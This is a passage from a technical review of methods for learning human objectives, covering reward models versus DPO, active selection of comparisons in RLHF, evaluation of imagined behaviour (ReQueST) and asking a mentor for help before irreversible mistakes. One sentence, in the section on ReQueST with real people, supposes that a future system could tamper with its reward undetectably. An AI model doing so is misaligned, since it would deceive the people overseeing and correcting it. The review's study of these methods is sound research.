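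Their explanation is a generation-verification gap, where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A good summary is easier to recognize than to write, so a simple reward model may be enough to recognize one. In support of this, a much smaller reward model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the size of the language model. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, and training on a simple reward model limits the search to policies that are best for some simple reward. DPO searches all policies because its implied reward is the policy in another form.

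If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when producing an answer is no harder than checking it. To test this, Swamy and colleagues first limited summaries to two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan, and the reward model improved the win rate by about 1% at most. They then scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written reference summary in order. Checking this score requires the reference, and a model that had it could copy it. The reward model gave no improvement in this test, although further direct training helped slightly, so the models had not reached the highest possible score.

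Both tests support the explanation, but they also changed other things. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve, and GPT-4o, rather than people, judged them. Using GPT-4o probably doesn't matter, since the advantage persisted when it ranked summaries of normal length. Swamy and colleagues also tested several rival explanations. For example, nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that the extra training examples caused the advantage.

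With unlimited comparisons, the advantage should disappear even on difficult tasks, because the data would determine the right response in every situation. The experiments used far too few comparisons to test this prediction. The difference between the two routes stayed about the same as the number of comparisons varied, which is compatible with the explanation.

This experiment compares two uses of the same feedback, so it doesn't show that comparisons are better than labels. Preferring simple rewards helps only if the intended reward is simple, which is doubtful in CoinRun.

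### Bounds for imitation

An agent that learns from an expert also has to decide when to ask for help. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies an expert whose recommended actions are sometimes wrong. The learner asks only when the gap between the probabilities of its two best actions is small relative to its uncertainty about them.

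The bound on the number of requests depends on the expert's margin, the difference between the probabilities of the expert's first and second choices. It also depends on the eluder dimension, which measures how many situations in a row can each reveal something that earlier answers did not settle. For models that use a weighted sum of d features, the eluder dimension is of order d. If the margin is always above ε and each episode has H steps, the bound is of order H²d²/ε² requests, apart from logarithms. The number of episodes appears only inside a logarithm, so an agent that runs for long enough asks about a tiny share of its steps. With 20 steps per episode, 10 features and a margin of 0.5, the expression gives 160,000 requests, so the bound guarantees no saving until the agent has taken more than 160,000 steps.

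The result assumes that the learner's set of models includes a correct model of the expert. It also requires the expert to be confident, but only in situations that the expert's best policy would reach. This matters for unfamiliar inputs because a human driver, for example, may be unsure what to do in an emergency that only the learner's mistakes would cause.

Asking the expert during the task can be essential if the expert sometimes errs. Sekhari and colleagues construct tasks of H steps in which a learner that only watches demonstrations needs on the order of 2ᴴ of them, or about a million for 20 steps. The difference between asking and only watching is not this large if the expert never errs.

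In a companion result, the expert compares actions instead of recommending them. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that keeps every preference function compatible with the answers so far. It asks the expert to compare two actions only if those functions disagree about which action is best. For one-step decisions, the number of questions is at most of order d²/Δ², ignoring logarithms and some other factors. Here d is the eluder dimension and Δ is the smallest margin by which the expert prefers the best action to any other. With d equal to 10, halving Δ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises this expression from 2,500 to 10,000. If Δ is close to zero, the bound allows a question at every step.

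This result also assumes that the right preference function is in the learner's set and that preferences are consistent, so an expert who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The answers can be noisy, but the learner must know how the strength of a preference affects the chance of a mistake.

The two bounds don't show that comparisons need fewer answers than action labels. They have a similar form, and a strong preference between two actions is not the same as a high probability of recommending one of them. But comparisons can let the learner outperform the expert. The expert judges each action by the reward that would follow if the expert took over afterwards. An agent that always takes the best action by this standard can do better than an expert who sometimes chooses badly. Copying the expert's recommended actions doesn't guarantee this improvement.

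### A bound for preference learning

Earlier bounds for choosing comparisons in RLHF described the worst case, however easy the actual problem was. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* gives the first bound that depends on the particular set of pairs. The learner has a fixed pool of response pairs and wants to predict the preferred response in every pair, with a small probability of any mistake. A pair with a large reward difference needs only a rough estimate, whereas a near-tie needs a precise one. The learner should therefore ask about the pair with the largest value of

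uncertainty − |estimated reward difference|

A negative value means that the learner already knows which response is better with high confidence, even if it doesn't know by how much.

Suppose d pairs each depend on a different feature. The reward difference is 1 in every pair but one, where it is a small ε. A method that reduces uncertainty evenly needs on the order of d/ε² answers, because it measures every feature as precisely as the hardest one requires. The new rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε equal to 0.1, these expressions give 10,000 and 200. Half of the 200 would go to the near-tie, where choosing the worse response does the least harm.

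The bound assumes that reward differences are weighted sums of known features, that answers follow a known model such as Bradley-Terry, and that no pair is exactly tied. It also assumes that asking about the same pair again gives an independent answer, whereas Hopkins and colleagues assume that the person repeats any mistake.

The main term of the bound is close to the lowest possible when reward differences are moderate. Ignoring logarithms and fixed constants, it is at most about 1.2 times a theoretical minimum if no difference is larger than 2, and at most about 19 times if differences can reach 5. This guarantee covers the pairs in the pool, and extends to unfamiliar responses only if the same features and weights still describe what people want.

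## How many answers have the approaches needed in experiments?

In the experiment closest to a direct comparison of the two approaches, participants had five minutes each to answer questions, and a language model then had to predict their choices. For article recommendation, open-ended questions led to better predictions than labels did. Larger experiments measured the number of comparisons needed instead of minutes. The reported reductions were six- to tenfold or more, but these experiments used simulated judges instead of people.

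### Five minutes of questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people about their preferences and then predict their choices. They call the approach generative active task elicitation, because the model writes its own questions instead of picking inputs from a pool. Each of their 388 participants used one of six methods:

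- labelling news articles drawn at random from a pool of 160,000, by saying whether they would like to read each one
- labelling articles that an active learner chose from the same pool
- writing a short description of their preferences
- labelling examples that GPT-4 invented, such as an article about fusion cuisine
- answering yes-or-no questions from GPT-4, such as whether they enjoy articles about health
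- answering open-ended questions from GPT-4, such as what their hobbies are and why they like them

Three of these methods use label queries, while the yes-or-no and open-ended questions are directly about the objective. These categories overlap because a label query is also a question. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) therefore treats active learning as a special case of asking questions about a task.

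After the five minutes, participants answered yes or no to a set of new cases. GPT-4 read the transcript of each participant's earlier answers and estimated the probability that they would say "yes" to each case. The three tasks concerned which articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses.

The main measure is the probability that GPT-4 gave to the answer the person chose. If GPT-4 put the chance of a "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. Li and colleagues calculated how much this score had risen after each minute of questioning, then took the area under the resulting curve, which gives a larger area to methods that learn quickly. For example, if two methods both raise the score by 0.10 in five minutes, the area is 0.45 for one that achieves the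 whole rise in the first minute and 0.25 for one that rises steadily throughout.

In article recommendation, having people respond to questions and examples that GPT-4 wrote led to better predictions than having them label articles from the pool, whether those were chosen at random or by active learning. Open-ended questions had the clearest advantage, which was statistically significant. This is good evidence that a few minutes of conversation can reveal more about a person's tastes than a few minutes of labelling, at least when the learner is a large language model. If someone mentions playing tennis, GPT-4 can use that to predict interest in an article about Serena Williams's serve, but only because it was trained on text about her. The same answer would have been almost useless to a network trained from scratch.

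The active learner in this comparison was a fairly weak baseline. It sorted the pool into 15 clusters of similar articles and took articles from each cluster in turn for variety. It didn't look for articles unlike those the model had seen, or for articles on which two plausible accounts of the person's tastes would disagree. In a trial with simulated people, choosing by uncertainty or at random worked about as well as choosing for variety. A standard acquisition rule would therefore probably not have changed the result, but a rule that looked for articles that distinguish between plausible accounts might have.

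The other two tasks had no pool of examples, so the written description was the only alternative to the model's questions. On the moral task, the questions did not do significantly better than the description, possibly because a paragraph can cover most of someone's views on stealing bread but not all of their reading preferences.

The email results are harder to interpret. In the 2023 version of the paper, only the invented examples significantly improved GPT-4's predictions over those it made before asking anything. In the published version, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), open-ended questions significantly outperformed written descriptions on this task. The descriptions may have been the problem, since they made predictions slightly worse than no information did. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People who can't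 state their rule in advance may still recognize a good example, which is an argument for label queries in technical tasks like this one.

Participants also rated how mentally demanding their method was. They generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to label examples or answer yes or no. An open-ended question can therefore save time but still take more mental effort.

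### Replacing people with language models

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but no one seems to have repeated this comparison with human participants and a newer model. Most later studies have improved the questions and used simulated participants.

Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask the most informative question it could. *BED-LLM* (2025) instead estimates the information gain of possible questions and asks the one with the highest estimate. In one test, the system learned a user's taste in films, with a second language model playing the user according to a written profile. Another language model rated how well the recommended films fitted the profile. The system's recommendations scored higher than those from a model that was only told to ask good questions, and those from a rule that chose questions only by how uncertain the answer was.

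The advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model. A questioner can probably guess a user's answers more easily when the two share assumptions, so tests that use one model for both roles may overstate how well simple prompting would work with people.

*TO-GATE* (2025) trains a language model to ask clarifying questions, penalizing it for ineffective ones, and trains a second component to summarize what the answers imply. It outperformed earlier methods on standard tests, but GPT-4 generated the conversations, and *TO-GATE* acknowledges that real people may answer differently. How much this difference matters probably depends on the task. When Li and colleagues replaced their participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters, generally the same methods did well with the characters as with people on articles and emails, but not on the moral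 questions.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) recruited 450 people for moral dilemmas and 449 for films. But it compared two versions of a model of each participant's preferences rather than comparing questions with labels, so it can't show whether the 2023 result still holds.

### 20,000 comparisons against 200,000

A five-minute conversation teaches a model about one person. Developers who use RLHF want a model to respond well to everyone's prompts, and they collect comparisons in the tens or hundreds of thousands. In March 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported that much of this effort may be unnecessary. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four ways of training Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters:

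1. Offline RLHF follows the standard pipeline and collects every comparison on responses written by the starting model.
2. Periodic RLHF works in rounds of 25,600 comparisons. After each round it retrains the reward model and the language model on everything collected so far, and the improved language model writes the responses for the next round.
3. Online RLHF adjusts both models after every 64 comparisons. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compares two of them picked at random.
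4. Information-directed exploration is the same as online RLHF, except that the system picks the two responses whose comparison should be most informative.

The system picks the pair with the most ensemble disagreement, meaning the pair for which 100 small networks' estimates of the winner vary most. These networks share the reward model's main body and add less than 5% to its size.

For example, one prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral".

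Information-directed exploration matched, with fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the judge would prefer the trained model's response to the starting model's.

### Where the tenfold gain comes from

The tenfold figure compares the best of the four algorithms with the worst, so it combines the effects of several changes. Asghari and colleagues conclude that updating online and choosing pairs by uncertainty each bring very large gains, but they don't quantify either separately. Comparing information-directed exploration with online RLHF shows the effect of careful choice most clearly, since the two are otherwise almost the same. Offline RLHF differs from both in more ways. Its judge compares only responses from the starting model, so the reward model learns little about the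 better responses that appear later in training.

Part of the online gain also comes from a change to the training. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive number, called an affirmative nudge, to the training signal that makes the language model more or less likely to give a response. Suppose the reward model gives one response a 60% chance of beating another. The signals would normally be +0.10 for the first and −0.10 for the second. A nudge of 0.02 changes them to +0.12 and −0.08. This requires no extra answers and is separate from the choice of which questions to ask.

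The judge was another reward model, built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It chose between responses at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model. The learner's reward model assumes that choices follow this same pattern, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when people's mistakes follow a different pattern or when people want different things.

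The paper also projects that the gain would reach 1,000-fold with a million comparisons. This is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted each algorithm's win rate with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)⁻ᵇ

where n is the number of comparisons, and a and b are constants for that algorithm. A larger b means faster improvement. To get from a tenfold gain at 20,000 comparisons to a 1,000-fold gain at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the efficient algorithm as for offline RLHF. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the gain at a million comparisons would be about 230-fold. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so the projection for offline RLHF, a billion comparisons, is 5,000 times beyond the data.

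Versions that updated the language model directly, without a reward model, improved on offline RLHF but did clearly worse than online RLHF. This result fits the theory that using a reward model can reduce the data needed when good responses are easier to recognize than to write. It is weaker evidence than a controlled test would provide, because it shows only the best result that one team could get without a reward model.

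Others are still improving such methods. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add an uncertainty bonus to DPO. They describe each pair of responses by a list of numbers ψ and keep a matrix V that records which kinds of pair the judge has already compared. The bonus is proportional to

√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ)

If V starts as the identity matrix and the judge has compared 99 pairs that differ only in the same feature, by one unit each time, the bonus for another such pair is a tenth of its initial value. The bonus for a pair that differs only in an untested feature hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues report that their method gets better results than other exploration methods, but they don't report a comparison with the DeepMind algorithm.

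### Large differences instead of close calls

The most informative comparisons are not always the best ones to train on. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of choosing which responses to compare. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, and an ensemble of small networks estimated the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate. Another language model rated the chosen responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions.

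The researchers trained a language model directly on the resulting comparisons with DPO and tested it on four benchmarks. They separately trained a reward model on the comparisons and tested it on RewardBench 2. The table shows the improvement over the starting model for six of the nine methods. Differences below 0.008 in the first column of numbers and 0.02 in the second could be due to chance.

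| How the method picks two responses | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax: most uncertain which is better | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling: two that could each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS: one that could be the best, one that could be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
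| DeltaQwen: one from a large model, one from a small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB, the researchers' own methods, the language model outperformed one trained on 60,000 random comparisons. But the reward model needed about 40,000 chosen comparisons to match the result of using the full dataset without active selection.

The older methods, InfoMax and double Thompson sampling, did worse than random selection at training the language model. Double Thompson sampling tends to pick two strong responses, and the judge's choice between them gives the language model little to learn from. A choice between a good response and a much worse one gives a clearer signal.

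This seems to conflict with the DeepMind result, where choosing the most uncertain pair worked well. A likely explanation is that DPO trains the language model on the same pairs that the judge compares, so each pair has to be both worth asking about and useful for training. The DeepMind system could separate these roles by asking the judge about uncertain pairs to improve its reward model, then also training the language model on the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest, which required no further answers. The reward-model column fits this explanation, because there InfoMax did about as well as random choice instead of worse.

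DeltaQwen needs no answers, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about human effort. It assumes that a response from a model with 32 billion parameters is better than one from a model with 0.6 billion. Training on these pairs produced the best language model in the table and by far the worst reward model. The language model's advantage largely disappeared when the researchers replaced DPO with two similar training algorithms. If a method can score so well without a judge, these benchmarks must mostly measure general quality, which bigger models already have, so they are a poor test of whether a learner has worked out which of several goals people intended.

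The saving also doesn't account for the large amount of computing the method needs. Thirty models have to respond to every prompt before the system picks two responses, so the method makes sense only when judgements cost more than responses. No people took part here either, although Melikidze and colleagues suggest adding an interface to collect human judgements.

### Comparisons from a crowd

Zhou and Biyik did test their method on people's comparisons, and there the benefit of choosing questions carefully disappeared. Their subspace method tracks uncertainty about a neural reward model without training many copies of it. A short period of ordinary training shows which directions in the network's parameters matter most. The method then describes the network with only 200 numbers z, and recovers the full set of parameters as

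θ = Az + θ*

where θ* is the network after the short training period and A is a fixed matrix. After each comparison, an algorithm called an extended Kalman filter shifts its estimate of z in proportion to how surprising the answer was, and reduces its uncertainty accordingly.

The main tests used 12 simulated tasks, including running robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. After eight starting comparisons, the learner could ask 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs of recordings. A program answered them, getting about 5 to 15% wrong. Zhou and Biyik measured how well each reward model predicted answers to new questions, averaged over the whole series of questions.

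Choosing questions by information gain improved this score by 0.12 for an ordinary ensemble of five networks. For the subspace method, the improvement was only 0.01, which was not statistically significant. By these averages, the subspace method did better with random questions than the ensemble did with chosen ones, so improving how the learner uses its answers helped more than improving its questions.

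When the answers came from a crowd of human annotators, none of the five methods tested did better with chosen questions than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik think the likely reason is that the annotators wanted different things. If half of them prefer a fast robot and half a careful one, no single reward function can predict their choices between fast and careful movements better than chance, however well the learner picks its questions. The subspace method assumes a single annotator, so this result is more a warning about pooling people's answers than evidence against choosing questions for one person. The problem is still serious for RLHF, because developers normally pool answers from many people.

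Better predictions also didn't lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained simulated robots on the learned rewards, the robots performed about equally well whichever method had produced the rewards. They did about as well as robots trained on the true reward, or slightly worse.

### Measured human effort

The table lists these results beside three from earlier experiments in which the training data fitted two rules or goals.

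| Experiment | Unit | Result | Baseline | Unlabelled data or pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE in CoinRun | Bit | With 1 bit, got the coin in 71.7% of levels instead of 59.1% | Standard agent with no answer and no practice on new levels | Images from 50 new levels, then 100,000 steps of practice |
| DivDis on Waterbirds | Label | 4 labels beat 128 | Adding the labels to the training set, or retraining the last layer | Unlabelled pictures from the new situation |
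| Tamkin and colleagues on Waterbirds | Label | One fifth as many labels for the same accuracy | Random choice from the same pool | Pretrained image model, and a pool with some mismatched pictures |
| Li and colleagues, articles | Minute | 5 minutes of open-ended questions beat 5 minutes of labelling | Random or varied articles | GPT-4's pretraining |
| Asghari and colleagues | Comparison (simulated) | Fewer than 20,000 matched 200,000 | Offline RLHF | Pretrained language model and 200,000 prompts |
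| Melikidze and colleagues, language model | Comparison (AI judge) | 5,000 to 10,000 beat 60,000 | Random pairs | Pretrained language model, and responses from 30 others |
| Zhou and Biyik, crowd | Comparison | 60 chosen questions did no better than 60 random ones | Random choice by the same method | Recordings of simulated robots |

These savings can't be ranked by size, although DivDis has the largest at a factor of 32, because the kinds of answers are too different. A comparison carries at most one bit of information, a label from a list of 182 species can carry up to 7.5 bits, and a sentence about someone's hobbies has no fixed limit. The time per answer also varies. If a person needs a minute to read and compare two long responses, 20,000 comparisons take 333 hours and cost $4,000 at the $12 an hour that Li and colleagues paid. Labeling four pictures of birds takes a few seconds.

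A ratio also depends on what the baseline lacked. If online RLHF with random pairs needed 40,000 comparisons to match offline RLHF, choosing the pairs carefully would account for only a factor of two in the tenfold gain. The rest would come from fresh responses and more stable training.

The ratio between the same two methods can also change during training. In the DeepMind experiment, the gain grew as comparisons accumulated, whereas AHA's lead on noisy images shrank as labels accumulated.

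The last column lists requirements that the ratios leave out, such as the unlabelled examples that ACE used in addition to its single bit and DivDis used in addition to its four labels. The ratios also leave out pretraining, though a developer who already has a pretrained model needs no more of it.

The experiments also had different goals. ACE and DivDis were tested on resolving an ambiguous task, while the language-model experiments measured average quality. The DeepMind team drew its test prompts from the same collection as its training prompts, so a model could match offline RLHF on them and still pursue the wrong goal on a rare, unfamiliar prompt.

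A fair comparison would need a task in which training leaves the goal ambiguous, and both approaches would have to use the same pretrained model and unlabelled examples. One group of people would label the inputs on which the candidate objectives differ most, and another would answer questions about the objective itself. The researchers would time both groups and test both resulting models on inputs unlike any in training.

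## What should a learner do when a mistake cannot be undone?

A learner can recover from mislabelling a bird or missing a coin, but a self-driving car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. When mistakes are irreversible, the timing of the learner's questions matters as well as their content. It can ask people about imagined dangerous situations before it acts, or start work and stop to ask when something looks unfamiliar. If nobody is available to answer, it may have to do nothing.

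### Labels for imagined behaviour

Feedback on real behaviour can come too late. As DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) points out, an agent trained on such feedback has to visit an unsafe state before a person can comment on it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST that asks about behaviour that has never happened:

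1. The system trains a model of the environment on recordings of an agent moving around in it, for example at random. The model predicts what each action will lead to.
2. It uses this model to compose short sequences of imagined behaviour.
3. A person labels each step of a sequence as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Several neural networks train on these labels, and their average prediction serves as the reward model.
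5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied with the reward model. Only then does the agent act in the real environment, using the environment model to look ahead and the reward model to choose among possible actions.

ReQueST uses label queries on unfamiliar inputs to infer an objective, which the agent can pursue in situations that nobody labelled. In one experiment, the reward was 1 for a good step, −10 for an unsafe step and 0 for a neutral step. If the networks assigned a position probabilities of 80% neutral, 10% good and 10% unsafe, its predicted reward was −0.9, so the agent avoided positions with even a modest chance of being unsafe.

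In each round, the system composes four kinds of sequence:

- Some maximize the networks' disagreement, so that the labels are likely to change the reward model.
- Others have a high predicted reward. If the reward model is wrong about them, the person can correct it before an agent exploits the error.
- Sequences with a low predicted reward supply examples of unsafe behaviour, which ordinary recordings seldom contain.
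- Novel sequences differ as much as possible from those already labelled. They help early on, when the networks' disagreement is a poor guide to what they don't know.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simple navigation task, in which an agent had to reach a goal region in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. The agent started from the bottom left corner in training but from the top right corner in the test, so in the test it had to get around the trap. The reward model began with a few demonstrations of an agent moving up and right to the goal, and wrongly extrapolated that going further in that direction was good too. The first high-reward queries were therefore in the top right corner, and labeling them "neutral" corrected the error. Later, the high-reward queries were concentrated inside the goal, the low-reward ones inside the trap, and the uncertain ones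 along the edges of both.

The resulting reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered one. Two baselines requested labels only for what an agent did in the training environment. They rarely got near the trap, learned about none of the unsafe states, and produced agents that failed 75% of the time.

This task strongly favoured ReQueST. The researchers programmed the rules of movement instead of having the system learn them, queries could place the agent anywhere on the map, and a program simulated the user. When the test started from the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes worse. Asking about random positions also worked, but more slowly. Most of the advantage therefore came from being able to ask about places the agent hadn't visited, and choosing the queries carefully mainly reduced the number of labels needed.

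### Informative or realistic queries

The most informative imagined case may be one that could never occur, or one that a person can't make sense of. ReQueST therefore chooses the sequence τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how well τ serves one of the four purposes, p is its probability under the environment model, and λ sets the weight given to realism. With λ at zero, the system can propose almost anything. With a very high λ, it proposes only what the environment model considers plausible.

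The best value of λ, the weight given to realism, varied by task. The navigation task required a λ of zero, since no realistic step from the starting corner leads into the trap. In a car-racing game, the system did best when every sequence followed the environment model. An intermediate value worked best for handwritten digits, where the classifier was trained on 5 to 9 and tested on 0 to 4. Reddy and colleagues conclude that realism should count for more when future situations will resemble training, and for less when they will differ.

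The designer has to guess how much future situations will differ from training. In CoinRun, an environment model trained on ordinary levels would put the coin beside the right-hand wall in every realistic query. To ask a useful question, the system would have to generate levels that are very unlikely under its model.

### ReQueST with real people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty people spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the environment model. Feedback on imagined behaviour took only another 10 hours. A contractor watched each clip and drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment, instead of choosing labels.

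The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward collected all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. Overall, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes the contractors made while exploring. Removing the recordings of these mistakes and retraining made no significant difference to the agent's safety.

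In a second arena, the ordinary agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks. The agent pushed the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because its reward came from people's judgements of what they saw.

The simple labels from the original experiments worked badly here. Only about 10 of the first 500 imagined clips showed the agent eating an apple, so a reward model trained on "good", "unsafe" and "neutral" had almost no examples of success. The curves were more informative because they also showed whether the agent was getting closer to an apple. But the contractors drew them according to instructions about apples and edges, and the researchers added a programmed bonus for eating an apple. The experiment therefore shows that people can teach a known goal safely, but it doesn't test whether their answers can resolve ambiguity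 about what the goal is.

Rahtz and colleagues also note that some dangers arise without warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the instant it lets go, so there are few nearly unsafe states to learn from. People must also be able to recognize danger, and they may not be able to if a future system tampers with its reward in ways they can't detect.

Composing the queries is slow, and the person has to stay available for many rounds. A newer method, DROPJ, avoids this by having the person generate the simulated behaviour. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), users played a driving game for a few minutes inside a learned simulator, where crashing was harmless. They then compared pairs of clips from their own play and gave a reason for each choice.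 If someone preferred a clip only because it made better progress, the reward model might be trained towards a 75% probability that this clip is better, a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. If the reason was that the other clip was unsafe, the target could be 100%, which makes the difference as large as training allows. In tests with real users, letting people generate the clips greatly reduced computing time, and the reasons made the deployed agent safer, though they sometimes worsened performance or another aspect of safety.

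The form of a question also affects its cost. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a robot that knows its task but not which side effects people mind, such as breaking a vase. It can ask a person to approve an action, correct it, rate its severity or demonstrate a safe one. The robot scores each format partly by

ψ / (V × C)

where ψ is the probability that the person will answer in that format, C is the effort required, and V is the mismatch that remained between the robot's predictions and people's answers after it last used the format. It also gives a bonus to formats it has seldom tried. This used feedback efficiently in simulation, but the method assumes that every answer is immediate and correct.

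### A mentor at the moment of doubt

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that starts work without knowing which actions are safe but can ask a mentor at any step. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, they prove that, under certain conditions, the agent becomes almost as safe as its mentor while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

In their model, the agent faces T situations one after another. In each, it either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own, and the aim is for the total regret,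 not just the average per step, to approach zero as T grows. The agent never observes the probabilities, so all its information about safety comes from the mentor.

The proof needs three main assumptions:

- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance D apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × D, where L is a constant. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call this local generalization.
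- The mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that an agent could learn by standard methods if mistakes were harmless. For some sets, the situations must also not be too concentrated in any small region.
- The agent can measure how far a new situation is from those it has already asked about.

Local generalization alone isn't enough. Suppose situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 sections, and the safe action in each section is independent of the others. The wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. An agent that faces a million random situations but asks only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 0.001%, although the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell use a construction like this to prove that, without the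 second assumption, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in some cases.

With all three assumptions, a fairly simple algorithm works. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy. Occasionally, at random times, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of policies that don't match the answer. At each step, it draws a policy according to the weights and considers that policy's action. If the mentor has taken the same action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

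The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the cost of each. The weights limit the number, since policies that often disagree with the mentor lose influence. The similarity rule limits the cost. If the agent acts without asking, the mentor must have taken the same action within some distance r, so by local generalization the added risk is at most L × r. A smaller r makes mistakes cheaper but leads to more questions. With n features describing each situation, a suitable choice of r gives, apart from logarithms and factors for the difficulty of the problem,

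regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and questions of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

For a million steps and one feature, these expressions give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. For ten features, the regret is 0.52 and the number of questions is about 720,000, so the agent might still ask on most steps and be much less safe than the mentor. Halving that regret would take about two million times as many steps. These are upper bounds, so an actual agent might do better, but they guarantee little for a robot that sees through a camera.

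### Actions with permanent effects

An agent usually has to achieve something as well as stay safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that earn reward in an environment where one action can permanently rule out good outcomes. In the paper's example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to "Heaven", with high reward forever, and the other to "Hell", with low reward forever. Trying one to find out which is which could leave the agent in Hell permanently, but a single answer from the mentor would give it the same information safely.

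Some earlier guarantees miss this kind of failure because they compare the agent with the best it could do from its current state. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, since no action would help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

Their proof splits the difference into two parts. The first is how much worse the agent's situations are than those the mentor would have reached, assuming the mentor's actions in both. The second is how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the situations the agent reached. The earlier safety guarantee limits both parts. Because the algorithm never observes the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe, its guarantee holds for any probabilities that satisfy the assumptions, including the probability of reaching a particular set of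 situations. If the total regret for safety is R, the regret for reward is at most (T + 1)R. As R approaches zero, so does the average loss of reward per step.

The total loss of reward and the number of questions are both at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring smaller factors. With ten features and a million steps, this is about 530,000. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation, and the agent has to learn everything from the mentor's answers because it starts with no data.

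A more basic problem is that the agent must measure similarity perfectly. In the paper's example, the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 millimetres. Local generalization then holds only if the agent treats spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as very different. The agent would likewise have to treat a CoinRun level with a misplaced coin as very different from the training levels, but the detectors tested on CoinRun didn't reliably detect the misplaced coin.

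The agent also learns only what the mentor would do, so the method doesn't train it to do better than the mentor. ReQueST infers a goal and can improve on the behaviour it was shown. In the car-racing game, its agent drove faster and covered more new road than the slow, cautious demonstrations it started from.

### Doing nothing

A mentor may be unavailable or slow to answer. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that can either follow a policy it has already learned or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for following the policy changes only gradually as situations become less like training, and the policy is known to be worthwhile in the most typical situation.

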